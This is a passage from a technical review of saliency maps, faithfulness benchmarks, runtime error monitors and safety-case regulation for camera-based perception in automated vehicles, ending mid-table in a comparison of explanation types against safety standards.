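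Retraining has a drawback, because the new networks are not the one the engineer wants to explain. Suppose a sign classifier uses only the left half of each digit, and a faithful map marks that half. After the benchmark removes that half, a new network can learn to use the right half, and its accuracy may stay high. The faithful map would then get a poor score. The benchmark measures where the dataset contains information about the class, which may differ from what one network uses.

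Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring a map usually improves its score. Blurring uses only the map, so it can't add any information about the network. In the notation of information theory,

I(Z; blurred map | X) ≤ I(Z; map | X)

where X is the image, Z stands for the network and the saliency method, and I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Yet blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a variant of the benchmark. The benchmark seems to reward compact shapes. On a dataset of bird photographs, removing half of the pixels at random left retrained networks with an accuracy of 71%, while removing one random rectangle of the same area left them with 28%. Neither choice used any information about a network.

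Traffic sign crops would probably be even more vulnerable to this. The sign is in the middle of nearly every crop, so a map that always marked the middle would remove the sign and get an excellent score for any classifier.

### An audit of pedestrian detections

In a 2026 audit, Florez-Zela examined whether deletion scores can be compared between groups of pedestrians. The detector, YOLOv8s, found 4,386 of 6,000 labelled pedestrians from PIE and 4,747 of 6,000 from JAAD, two datasets of footage from moving cars. The audit used 300 detected pedestrians from each dataset, 100 each from the lowest, middle and highest thirds by the detector's confidence.

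D-RISE produced the maps, and the deletion test blacked out their highest-ranked pixels in 25 steps. The response is the overlap with the original box multiplied by the confidence, and f₀ is the response before any deletion, which Florez-Zela calls detection strength. The f₀ and deletion score columns show averages from the audit, and the last column shows the deletion score divided by f₀.

| Group | f₀ | Deletion score | Score / f₀ |
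|---|---|---|---|
| PIE, low confidence | 0.338 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| PIE, middle | 0.577 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| PIE, high | 0.742 | 0.200 | 0.27 |
| JAAD, low confidence | 0.229 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
| JAAD, middle | 0.434 | 0.063 | 0.15 |
| JAAD, high | 0.742 | 0.161 | 0.22 |

A lower deletion score is supposed to mean a more faithful map, but a curve that starts lower also has less area under it, which lowers the score. If two curves have the same shape and one starts at 0.8 and the other at 0.2, the first has four times the area, even though the maps rank the pixels equally well. The detector's scores are lowest for the pedestrians it barely detects, so these scores don't show that its maps are most faithful for them. The correlation between the deletion score and the starting value, f₀, was 0.70 in PIE, 0.82 in JAAD and 0.76 overall.

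Dividing by f₀ removes most of the trend in the table, but a ratio of averages is only a rough correction, and dividing each pedestrian's score by its own f₀ is unstable when f₀ is close to zero. This is a serious limitation for safety work, because engineers most need to know whether they can trust the maps for weak detections. Comparing the raw scores would reassure them for a reason unrelated to the maps.

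Florez-Zela instead compared the two datasets within bands of similar strength. In the three middle bands, from 0.2 to 0.8, PIE's deletion scores were higher by 0.034, 0.043 and 0.048, so its maps there seemed less faithful. These gaps are large compared with the overall average score of 0.112, and all three were statistically significant. In the weakest and strongest bands, the gaps were small and not significant.

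The same method on the same detector can therefore get different scores on different datasets, even when the detections are equally strong. The cause is unclear. Pedestrians in the two datasets may differ in size, lighting or how much of them is hidden, and black filling may affect each dataset differently. Florez-Zela advises against treating the gaps as safety margins.

The paper's text gives 0.5 as the largest share of the crop removed, but its list of settings gives 0.3. Either is more than enough to cover the pedestrian, who fills about a ninth of the crop, but the choice affects the absolute scores. The audit also leaves out the pedestrians the detector missed, who made up 27% of the sample in PIE and 21% in JAAD.

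The deletion score is more reliable for comparing two methods on the same detections, because f₀ is the same for both. D-RISE averaged 0.112 across the 600 pedestrians, compared with 0.350 for EigenCAM, which makes a map from the main pattern in one layer's activations. D-RISE probably found the more influential pixels, but this kind of test favours it because D-RISE also measures the effect of hiding pixels.

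### Maps trained to score well

Some recent methods optimise these scores directly. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a second network, Ra-NEM, to rank the pixels of any image in one pass. In each training step, the program picks a random number k, keeps the k highest-ranked pixels and replaces the rest with black, blur or noise, chosen at random. It then adjusts Ra-NEM to keep the original class probable.

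Across four image classifiers, Ra-NEM's average score, insertion minus deletion, was 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE. It took 0.004 seconds on average, while RISE took almost 13. But on VGG16, an older convolutional network, Ra-NEM came fifth and scored 0.139 less than RISE.

The filling had a large effect on the scores. These are the results for the classifier ConvNeXt.

| Filling | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated gradients |
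|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, which is reassuring, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 with black to 0.063 with blur. Ra-NEM was also trained with all three fillings, so its high scores partly reflect successful training. Testing it with a filling not used in training would be fairer.

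The training objective also favours pixels that are enough to keep the class. If either tail light is enough, Ra-NEM gets no reward for ranking the second one highly. Møller and colleagues did test the reverse, by blacking out the top-ranked pixels until the class changed. For ResNet50, this took 16.8% of the image with Ra-NEM and 24.2% with RISE. Ra-NEM also passed a version of the weight test, with a correlation of only 0.05 between its maps for trained and randomised networks. These results are more persuasive than the main score because Ra-NEM was not trained for either test.

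Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, search for a small mask separately for each image. Their method, SEAMS, minimises

average of ‖ g(altered image) − g(x) ‖² + λ × α

where g is the output to preserve, α controls how much of the image stays visible and λ sets the penalty for a large α. The output can be a class probability or an internal vector, so the method could also find the pixels that preserve a last hidden layer. For the same photograph, different outputs gave different masks.

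SEAMS fills the hidden areas with a mixture of blur and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph. The copy stops the search from relying on colours and textures that blur leaves behind. In a road scene, though, a flipped and warped copy of a van may put a second tail light elsewhere in the image. A mask that is sufficient with this filling may therefore not be sufficient when the hidden areas are filled with plain road.

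### A limit on what attributions can guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods cannot reliably answer certain questions about a network, however carefully an analyst computes the attributions. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the difference between the network's response to the input and its response to the baseline. It is linear if, when the network adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

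Let x, the brightness of a tail light, be a network's only input, with a value of 2 in the image and a baseline of 0. Three possible networks all give a response of 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. The first network's response rises steadily, the second's reaches 1 at x = 1 and then stays level, and the third's climbs to 2 at x = 1 and then falls. By completeness, the attribution is 1 − 0 = 1 in all three cases, so it cannot show that making the light slightly brighter would raise the first response, leave the second unchanged and lower the third.

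The theorem extends this to networks with many inputs. Suppose an analyst uses only the attribution to decide between two descriptions of how the network behaves near the image, such as "the response rises" and "the response falls". Sensitivity and specificity are the guaranteed chances of deciding correctly when one description or the other is true. For any decision rule,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

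which a coin toss also achieves. This result depends on two assumptions. The baseline must lie outside the range of changes that the question is about, as black usually does for small changes in brightness. And the networks under consideration must include ones that behave in either of the two ways near the image and follow a few straight segments elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for this.

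The guarantee is about the worst case, so attributions might still work well on networks that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether changing a single pixel by up to 10% of its range would raise the network's response, or affect it much at all. SHAP, integrated gradients, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were all close to guessing. Single pixels are a very hard test, however, because each has little influence. The theorem also covers groups of pixels, but the experiments do not show how well these methods would do for a patch the size of a wheel.

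*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is unsurprising, because a simple sum cannot describe a very complex function. This criticism seems overstated, since their counterexamples are themselves simple. The paper also proves that attributions can fail even for very simple functions when features are correlated, and that attributions to groups of features can avoid the problem. This matters for images, where neighbouring pixels are usually similar. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit on rankings of correlated features, which arises because equally good models can rely on different features.

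A gradient still correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change, and all of these methods still work for a network that is just a weighted sum. The theorem doesn't cover occlusion, because occlusion values need not add up to the score, but that doesn't make occlusion reliable for questions other than the one it tests.

An analyst can also skip the attribution and query the network directly. Suppose the response cannot change faster than a known rate L, and the question is whether changing one feature by up to δ ever moves the response by at least ε. Bilodeau and colleagues show that trying n random values never gives a false alarm, and detects such an effect with a probability of at least

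1 − ( 1 − 2ε / (Lδ) )ⁿ

If 2ε / (Lδ) is 0.1, 22 runs give a 90% chance of detection. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of features, and their example with ten pixels needs about 20,000. A narrower question can need far fewer. For example, one run is enough to find out whether a network still labels a van "vehicle" when a particular road-coloured patch covers its wheels.

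## Using activations and heatmaps as warnings while driving

A car processes too many frames a second for a person to study a saliency map for each one. A monitor instead reduces each frame to a single score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, so that the car can slow down or return control to the driver. The score has to be higher when the network's decision is likely to be wrong, but it doesn't have to explain that decision.

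Researchers have built such scores from both hidden-layer values and heatmaps. For the hidden-layer scores, the monitor compares an image with the images the network was trained on, whereas Kim and Joe compare it with a covered copy of itself.

### Distance from the training images

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018), in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*, call an image surprising if its activations differ from those the training images produced. Let α(x) be the vector of activations for image x in a chosen layer, and x(1) to x(N) the training images. Their first formula estimates how crowded the neighbourhood of the new vector is:

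density(x) = (1/N) Σ K( α(x) − α(x(i)) )

surprise(x) = −log density(x)

K is a bell-shaped function, so nearby training vectors add a lot to the density and distant ones almost nothing. A density of 0.1 gives a surprise of 2.3, and a density of 0.001 gives 6.9.

Their second formula works only for classifiers:

surprise(x) = ‖α(x) − α(a)‖ / ‖α(a) − α(b)‖

Here a is the training image closest to x among those the network puts in the same class as x, and b is the closest image to a from any other class. Suppose the network labels a new sign "80", the nearest "80" in the training data is at a distance of 2, and the nearest sign of another type is at a distance of 5 from that training "80". The surprise is 2/5, or 0.4. If the new sign were at a distance of 6 from the training "80" instead, the surprise would be 1.2. A steering network has no classes, so Kim, Feldt and Yoo use only the first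 formula for steering.

On handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the classifiers made more mistakes on more surprising test images. The team also tested whether surprise could detect adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a network fail. They report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen altered image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect detection gives 1.

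The results depended heavily on the layer, the formula and the type of alteration. With the density formula on the deepest layer of the CIFAR-10 network, the AUROC was 0.996 for one version of an attack and 0.527 for another. On the last hidden layer of the digit network, the density formula gave only 0.38 for a different attack. The altered digits tended to be less surprising than the normal ones, so an alarm would have gone off more often for the normal images. The distance formula gave 0.99 for the same layer and attack.

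A monitor that reads the network's own activations also can't detect a difference that the network doesn't represent, whichever formula it uses for surprise. Kim and Joe's imaginary network labels a road "straight" because the sky is blue. Given an image of a bend under a blue sky, it would produce a hidden vector close to those of the straight roads in its training data, so the surprise would be low even though the label was wrong.

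### Surprise in steering and road segmentation

The 2018 study included two steering networks for the Udacity driving data. Nvidia's Dave-2 has five convolutional layers, while Chauffeur combines a convolutional network with one that retains information from earlier frames. For Dave-2, the team used images that another program had generated, with black rectangles or changed lighting, to make similar networks give different outputs.

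They divided the range of surprise into intervals and counted how many contained at least one image. The ordinary test images covered 30% of the intervals for Dave-2. Adding images with one black rectangle raised this to 42%, images with several rectangles left it there, and images with changed lighting raised it to 76%.

The team then retrained Dave-2 on 100 altered images drawn from different parts of the range of surprise. The table shows the mean squared steering error on all the altered images of each kind, averaged over 20 retraining runs.

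| Alteration | Before retraining | Lowest quarter | Lowest half | Lowest three quarters | Whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One black rectangle | 0.4212 | 0.0586 | 0.0540 | 0.0554 | 0.0553 |
| Several rectangles | 0.0964 | 0.0539 | 0.0562 | 0.0544 | 0.0561 |
| Changed lighting | 0.3822 | 0.0573 | 0.0560 | 0.0570 | 0.0601 |

Retraining helped a great deal, but the choice of images hardly mattered. Images from the whole range should have offered the most variety, yet they never gave the best results. More importantly for a monitor, neither experiment measured whether surprise predicts steering errors on individual images. For Chauffeur, the team shows that the most surprising images look harder to recognise, which is encouraging but does not test the steering.

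Better evidence comes from a later study with Hyundai. Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, scored a network that assigns every pixel of a fisheye camera image to a class such as road, lane line or vehicle. Each pixel has its own feature vector just before the classification, so each pixel gets its own surprise. The density formula was too slow because it compares every new vector with every stored one. The team replaced it with the Mahalanobis distance:

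surprise(x) = √( (α(x) − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (α(x) − μ) )

where μ is the mean of the training vectors for the class and S their covariance matrix, which records how widely they spread in each direction. A vector 6 units from the mean scores 3 in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, and 12 where it is 0.5.

This version processed 54,980 pixels per second, compared with 249 for the density formula. The team samples 1,000 pixels for each class the network finds in a frame. With five classes, the calculation takes about 0.09 seconds instead of 20, which is nearly fast enough to use in a moving car. The faster formula could fail if the training vectors form two clusters, such as day and night, because the mean would lie in the empty space between them and the formula would rate an image there as normal. This doesn't seem to have happened at Hyundai, where the two formulas ranked images almost identically.

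Predictions tended to be less accurate for more surprising images. Across 2,186 test images, the correlation between an image's surprise and the overlap of the predicted and correct areas was −0.72 for road, −0.61 for road markings, −0.56 for vehicles and −0.46 for lanes. The most surprising images had complicated shadows, several vehicles or strong headlights at night, and the least surprising ones mostly showed empty road.

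Hyundai wanted to save money on labelling, which costs roughly $300 to $600 per second of video at the public prices the team quotes. If engineers skipped the least surprising half of the images and assumed that the network had labelled them correctly, fewer than 5% of the skipped images would have an overlap below 0.5 for vehicles, lanes or road markings. That error rate may be acceptable when the aim is to save on labelling, but a live monitor that skipped the same images would give no warning when the network missed most of a vehicle, lane or road marking.

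Averaging is another obstacle to live use. If the network labels a distant car entirely as road, the road's average surprise includes the car's pixels. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 sampled road pixels belong to the car and have a surprise of 30, while the rest have 5. The average rises only from 5 to 5.5. The team's pixel-by-pixel maps of surprise might show the car, but their image scores probably wouldn't.

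### Storing the patterns seen in training

A simpler kind of monitor records only whether each unit is on or off. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) describes how to build one and tests it on networks for handwritten digits and German traffic signs. After training, a program runs the training images through the network and stores the on-off patterns of one layer, grouped by class. If the network labels a new image "80" but the image's pattern isn't in the set for "80", the monitor raises an alarm.

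Requiring an exact match would be too strict. A layer with 40 units, like Kim and Joe's, has about 1.1 trillion possible on/off patterns, and their 5,860 vehicle training images can produce at most 5,860 of them. The monitor therefore also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one in a few units. If it allows up to two differences, each stored pattern covers itself, 40 patterns that differ in one unit and 780 that differ in two, for a total of 821. Allowing more differences reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar images through.

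The program stores the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact representation of a large set of on-off strings. In practice, the diagram can handle around 200 units. The last hidden layer of IDSIA's sign classifier has 300, so a monitor for it would have to leave some out. The method keeps the units with the most influence on the class. For the last hidden layer, this influence is the unit's output weight, so the selection also removes units that don't affect the decision.

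On-off patterns discard the size of each value, so a monitor that uses them can miss important changes. In the earlier three-unit example, covering a van's wheels changed the hidden vector from (3, 1, 2) to (2, 2.2, 2) and the label from "vehicle" to "non-vehicle", but all three units stayed on. If even one "non-vehicle" training image had all three units on, the monitor would accept the wrong label.

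*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) also describes monitors that store each unit's lowest and highest values across the training data. Such a monitor flags a unit that reaches 300 when it never exceeded 3 in training, which an on-off monitor would miss. But the range monitor checks each unit separately. If two units each ranged from 0 to 3 in training but were never high together, it would still accept an image for which both are at 3.

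An alarm from any of these monitors means that, judging by the chosen layer, the training data contained nothing similar to the current image. The network may still classify the image correctly. For example, a sign with an unusual sticker in one corner could produce a new activation pattern and still be labeled correctly.

### The shape of the heatmap as a signal

Heatmaps offer a different kind of evidence, because they depend on how the network uses the image in front of it. ThirdEye, which Stocco and three co-authors presented in 2022, was designed for self-driving cars. According to Yang and colleagues, it warns of unreliable decisions by using the entropy of attention maps. Entropy measures how evenly a map spreads its total:

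H = −Σ p(i) log p(i)

where p(i) is the share of the total in region i. With four regions that each have a quarter, H is 1.39. With 97% in one region and 1% in each of the others, it is 0.17.

Yang and colleagues object that attention does not necessarily show what a decision depends on. Kim and Canny's steering experiments support this, since more than half of the regions their attention maps highlighted had no measured effect. A monitor can still work when the map is unfaithful in this way. If attention reliably spreads over the bushes when a network is about to steer badly, its entropy is a useful alarm, even if the bushes have no effect on the steering. An unfaithful map becomes a problem when an engineer uses it to find out what caused the alarm.

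According to Yang and colleagues, Hacker and Seewig's 2023 method for traffic signs compares the heatmap with prototypes, or typical heatmaps. The comparison assumes that a network should use roughly the same parts of every "80" sign. If the heatmap for a new "80" marks the lower rim and the typical one marks the first digit, something may be wrong. The approach suits cropped images of signs because the sign is always in about the same place, whereas a busy junction has no typical heatmap.

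Matching a heatmap to a prototype checks where the evidence is, not what it looks like. If a classifier mistakes a blurred "30" for an "80", its heatmap may highlight the first digit, just as it would for a real "80", and the comparison would raise no alarm. A branch across a correctly classified sign could raise a false alarm.

### Predicting planning errors from six cameras

Yang and colleagues carried out the most detailed test of heatmaps as warnings for current driving models. They tested three planners (BridgeAD, UniAD and GenAD) that turn images from six cameras into a path. They started from maps of the image regions that shift the planned path when hidden or kept, then reduced each set of six maps to three numbers.

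The first is the entropy over all pixels of all six cameras. The second is the spread within each camera, which is the average squared distance of the importance from its centre, with more weight for cameras that have more of the total. The third is the Gini coefficient across cameras, a standard measure of inequality:

G = Σ | m(c) − m(c′) | / ( 2C × Σ m(c) )

where m(c) is the total importance in camera c, C is the number of cameras and the upper sum runs over all ordered pairs. G is 0 if all six cameras have equal totals and 0.83 if one camera has everything.

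Yang and colleagues expected trouble when a planner depends on very little of its input, which would mean low entropy, low spread and high inequality. This is reasonable but not obviously right, since a planner that brakes for a child in the road ought to depend mostly on the child. The paper's closing discussion also lists "spatially diffuse" reliance among the patterns that accompany risk, although the team had expected low spread.

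They tested the three numbers on all the validation samples of nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, using two measures of error. One was the average distance between the planned path and the path the car took. The other was whether the planned path hit any labelled object. A regression model combined the three numbers into one score for each measure.

The scores had a rank correlation with path error of 0.30 to 0.31 for all three planners. This is weak, since a rank correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation in the rankings. The scores were still useful for finding the worst cases. In scenes not used for fitting, the 10% of samples with the highest scores included 40% to 42% of the 10% with the largest path errors, compared with 10% for a random selection.

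The results for predicted collisions were stronger. The table gives the AUROC for different sets of inputs to the model.

| Inputs | BridgeAD | UniAD | GenAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number, spread and camera imbalance of objects | 0.611 | 0.552 | 0.635 |
| Ten further facts about the scene | 0.702 | 0.689 | 0.477 |
| Three heatmap statistics | 0.768 | 0.770 | 0.765 |
| Heatmap statistics and the ten facts | 0.802 | 0.794 | 0.772 |
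| Three statistics from RISE maps | 0.642 | 0.651 | 0.728 |

The first row tests whether the heatmaps reflect only how crowded the scene is. They clearly reflect more than that, and the advantage held in new scenes, where the heatmap statistics scored between 0.763 and 0.782. Of the three statistics, entropy was best for BridgeAD and UniAD, and spread was best for GenAD.

The second row is a harder comparison. Its ten facts, which include the car's speed, the number of objects within 5 metres and the number of approaching vehicles, narrow the gap to 0.07 for BridgeAD and 0.08 for UniAD. The 0.477 for GenAD is odd, because the car's speed alone reaches 0.648. A model that includes speed but does worse than speed alone is a poor benchmark, so GenAD's large gap means little. Adding the heatmap statistics to the ten facts improved all three results, which is the best evidence that the heatmaps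 add new information.

The AUROC depends heavily on which maps are used. It averaged 0.67 with RISE, which hides random parts of the images (last row). RISE maps were also less faithful than the other method's, so more faithful maps may give better warnings, but comparing two methods can't establish this. For BridgeAD and UniAD, the ten facts predicted collisions better than the RISE statistics did.

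The recorded scenes don't react to the planner, so a "collision" in this test means that the planned path overlaps the place where an object was in the recording. On a real road, the other driver might brake, and the planner would make a new plan a moment later and could correct its mistake. The data may also make vision seem less important than it is. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that the relatively simple scenes in nuScenes lead planners to underuse what they perceive. Yang and colleagues found a sign of this in UniAD, whose path error correlated more strongly with the car's speed (0.40) than with all three heatmap statistics combined.

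The computation is currently too slow for live use, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Even with GenAD, the fastest of the three, a warning would take 174 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 2.4 km.

Hidden-layer values are available as soon as the planner has run. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) use them in CATPlan, a small add-on module that takes a planner's internal vectors for motion and planning and estimates the collision loss, a penalty for collisions that is also used to train the planner. Surprise scores measure only whether a vector is unusual, but CATPlan learns which vectors go with collisions, so it could flag a familiar but dangerous situation. Its estimates may be unreliable in situations unlike any it was trained on, where a surprise score should work best.

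### What an AUROC of 0.77 means on the road

An AUROC of 0.77 means that, 77% of the time, a randomly chosen frame with a predicted collision has a higher score than a randomly chosen frame without one. A monitor in a car must instead evaluate one frame at a time against a fixed threshold.

If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.77 allows a threshold that catches 70% of the collisions and raises a false alarm on 30% of the safe frames. Suppose that 10 frames in every 1,000 lead to a collision:

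true alarms: 0.70 × 10 = 7

false alarms: 0.30 × 990 = 297

Only 7 of the 304 alarms are real, and the monitor still misses 3 collisions. If it checked two frames a second, it would raise about 36 false alarms a minute, though many would come in consecutive frames and seem to the driver like one long warning.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Under the same assumption, if the threshold is high enough that only 1% of safe frames trigger false alarms, the monitor catches about 10% of the collisions. In 1,000 frames, it gives 1 true alarm and about 10 false ones, and misses 9 collisions. To catch 7 in 10 collisions with half of its alarms real, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, which requires an AUROC of about 0.98.

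These figures also assume far more collisions than ordinary driving produces. If 1 frame in 100,000 led to a collision, the 70% threshold would give about 30,000 false alarms for each frame that did, whether or not it detected that frame. A car can't brake hard on such a signal, but it might use it where a false alarm does little harm, such as to save the recording.

Sorting recordings is a more realistic use. Engineers would find 7 of the 10 collisions by reviewing the 304 flagged frames, but would need to review about 700 randomly chosen frames to find as many. At the published speeds, computing Yang and colleagues' maps for all 1,000 frames would take about 2 days for GenAD and 15 days for UniAD.

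## What heatmaps can contribute to a safety case

An assurance case, which vehicle regulators usually call a safety case, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a main claim, such as "this shuttle is acceptably safe on this route in daylight", and divides it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test. One of these might be that the camera system detects pedestrians within 40 metres often enough. The evidence could be a test on 50,000 labelled pedestrians, together with an argument that those pedestrians resemble the ones on the route. A critic could dispute either the test results or the resemblance.

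### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the 2018 standard for functional safety, deals with malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems, such as a failed memory chip. Engineers list the hazards a malfunction could cause and rate each one by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. The ratings determine how strict the safety work must be.

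A network that has learned an imperfect rule can miss a pedestrian without malfunctioning. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that come from such limitations or from foreseeable misuse. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that the standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers have to reduce the risk from hazardous scenarios, including those nobody has identified yet.

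*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) states that neither standard explicitly mentions deep neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, was written for AI in road vehicles. It describes a causal chain in which a triggering condition, such as low sun, exposes a weakness in the network, the weakness produces an error, and the error spreads through the system. The safety analysis must identify the errors, faults and weaknesses in such chains. *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026) notes that ISO/PAS 8800 also lists explainability as a safety-related property.

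The University of York published AMLAS in 2021 as guidance, not a standard. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Developers build the assurance case for the machine-learning component as they work through these stages.

Pavlitska and colleagues applied the ISO 26262 procedure to the lack of explainability. They consider it indirectly hazardous, because engineers who can't validate or debug a network may overlook the ways it fails. Their safety goal is that engineers can monitor and trace perception failures. Either heatmaps or a good log might help with this.

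### Whether vehicle rules require explanations

The main duties in EU and UN vehicle rules are to document, test, monitor and record. None of the duties described below requires a manufacturer to explain why a network detected or missed a particular object, though an assessor may be able to ask.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for approving fully automated vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended it in March 2026. The original text covers vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a fixed route, and automated valet parking. Manufacturers must document that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk, meaning that it doesn't increase overall risk compared with manual driving in similar situations.

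The 2022 information document has seven entries on the safety concept, including an outline of the software architecture, how the manufacturer determines the system's logic, and a general explanation of the design features that keep the vehicle safe when something goes wrong. None covers which parts of an image the perception network uses. But these entries alone don't determine what an authority may demand when it assesses a vehicle against the regulation's technical annexes.

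Pavlitska and colleagues write that the EU AI Act requires transparency in high-risk applications such as automated driving, but Article 2 exempts products that fall under the vehicle type-approval rules from most of the Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission must instead take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, already applies. Its introduction, reproduced by Lexploria, lists technical requirements and provisions on audits, reporting and testing. A broader regulation on automated driving is not yet in force. The UN's vehicle forum approved it in June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month. However, the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation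 will be adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

The draft UN regulation requires manufacturers to make an assurance case, using claims, arguments and evidence, that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to a law firm's summary, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) confirm that the draft relies more on this case, on safety management and on monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. A parallel text for countries such as the United States and China is a non-binding template. The *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists six groups of provisions in the draft template, and explaining a network's outputs is not one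 of them.

This approach lets manufacturers submit heatmaps as evidence and leaves assessors to judge how strong that evidence is. Assessors may be poorly prepared to do this. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to establish an informal working group* records the concern that approval authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI.

Some policy advice goes further than the law. ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a non-binding report from an intergovernmental transport organisation with 69 member countries, recommends designing AI systems to explain how specific inputs lead to specific decisions.

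### From a heatmap to a safe vehicle

Suppose a manufacturer's assurance case includes heatmaps in which a pedestrian detector's evidence lies on the pedestrians. Getting from these pictures to the conclusion that the vehicle is safe takes five premises:

1. The maps are faithful to the network.
2. The marked features are the right ones.
3. The network uses them throughout its operating conditions, not just in the images someone inspected.
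4. A network that uses the right features makes dangerous errors rarely enough.
5. A vehicle with good enough perception drives safely.

If an assessor gave each of the five premises a 90% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, the probability of all five being true would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If one were false, the vehicle could still be safe, but the heatmaps would not be a reason to believe it was.

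The objection to the first premise is that a convincing heatmap can misrepresent the network. The manufacturer's best reply is to submit results from tests that alter the images, instead of heatmaps. Suppose engineers replace the pedestrian in each of 1,000 images with matching pavement, and the network stops detecting a pedestrian in 990 of them. They then keep the pedestrians and replace the surroundings, and the network still detects the pedestrian in 950. Neither test depends on a heatmap, and an assessor can repeat both with other replacements.

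Even a faithful heatmap marks only a location, which may contain several features. If a map highlights a road worker's torso, the detector may be using the shape of the body, the contrast with the asphalt or the high-visibility jacket. A detector that needed the jacket would produce convincing maps for road workers but miss people in dark coats. It's also often unclear which features the detector should use, since some background is legitimate context. Engineers can address much of this problem by writing down what must and must not affect the result before they see any maps, and then testing those requirements directly. For example, changing the colour of someone's coat should never make a detection disappear. Sometimes the requirement is clear from the task, as with a speed limit sign, where the digits must affect the result.

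Extending the result to all operating conditions is harder, for statistical reasons. If engineers inspect n randomly chosen images and find no case of the network using the wrong features, they can be 95% confident that the true share p of such cases satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.05, or roughly p ≤ 3/n

With 300 clean maps, up to 1% of images could still have the problem. Showing that it affects fewer than 1 image in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean maps. D-RISE took 70 seconds per image with the detector YOLOv3, so at that rate one graphics card would need 243 days to compute them. A person or a program would then have to judge every map correctly.

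The calculation also assumes that the images are a random sample of what the car will meet, but rare dangerous scenes are the most likely to be missing. ITF points out that scarce data makes it hard to show that a car is safe in such cases, even with ordinary scenario tests.

In a safety case, heatmaps are better used to look for faults than to try to prove that there are none. A single image can show that the detector sometimes depends on a high-visibility jacket, provided that an intervention confirms what the map suggests, while hundreds of reassuring images can't rule this out. Engineers can also search separately in the conditions that worry them most, such as rain at night.

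A network can use the right features and still get the answer wrong. Kim and Joe's classifier for 43 sign types misclassified about 9% of its test images, and a map centred on the digits can't show whether the network classified a 3 as an 8. The manufacturer therefore still has to measure the error rate, but the maps could help to justify applying that rate to places outside the test. Suppose two detectors each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, but one relies on the kerb beside the pedestrian. There is good reason to expect that detector to do worse on roads without kerbs. Another test would be needed to measure how much worse, since greater reliance on the background barely affected accuracy in the experiments with rendered traffic signs.

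Finally, good perception isn't enough for safe driving. The planner can respond badly to a correct detection, and the brakes can fail. A vehicle can also be safe with imperfect cameras if another sensor compensates for their errors. Heatmaps therefore support only a claim about one component. Other evidence can cover planning and braking, since no single piece of evidence has to support the whole safety case.

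### Nvidia's test of fit between methods and standards

Priyadershi and colleagues, who all work for Nvidia, derived 19 criteria from the passages in AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 that call for explanatory evidence. They then asked whether each of six types of explanation could in principle meet each criterion. A ranked list of features, for example, can't satisfy a criterion that requires a chain of causes, however accurate the ranking is.

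The best method was the structural causal model, which represents causes and effects as a diagram with arrows and an equation for each effect. In the table, a method scores 2 points for satisfying a criterion and 1 for partly satisfying it.

| Type of explanation | Satisfies | Partly meets | Fails | Points out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
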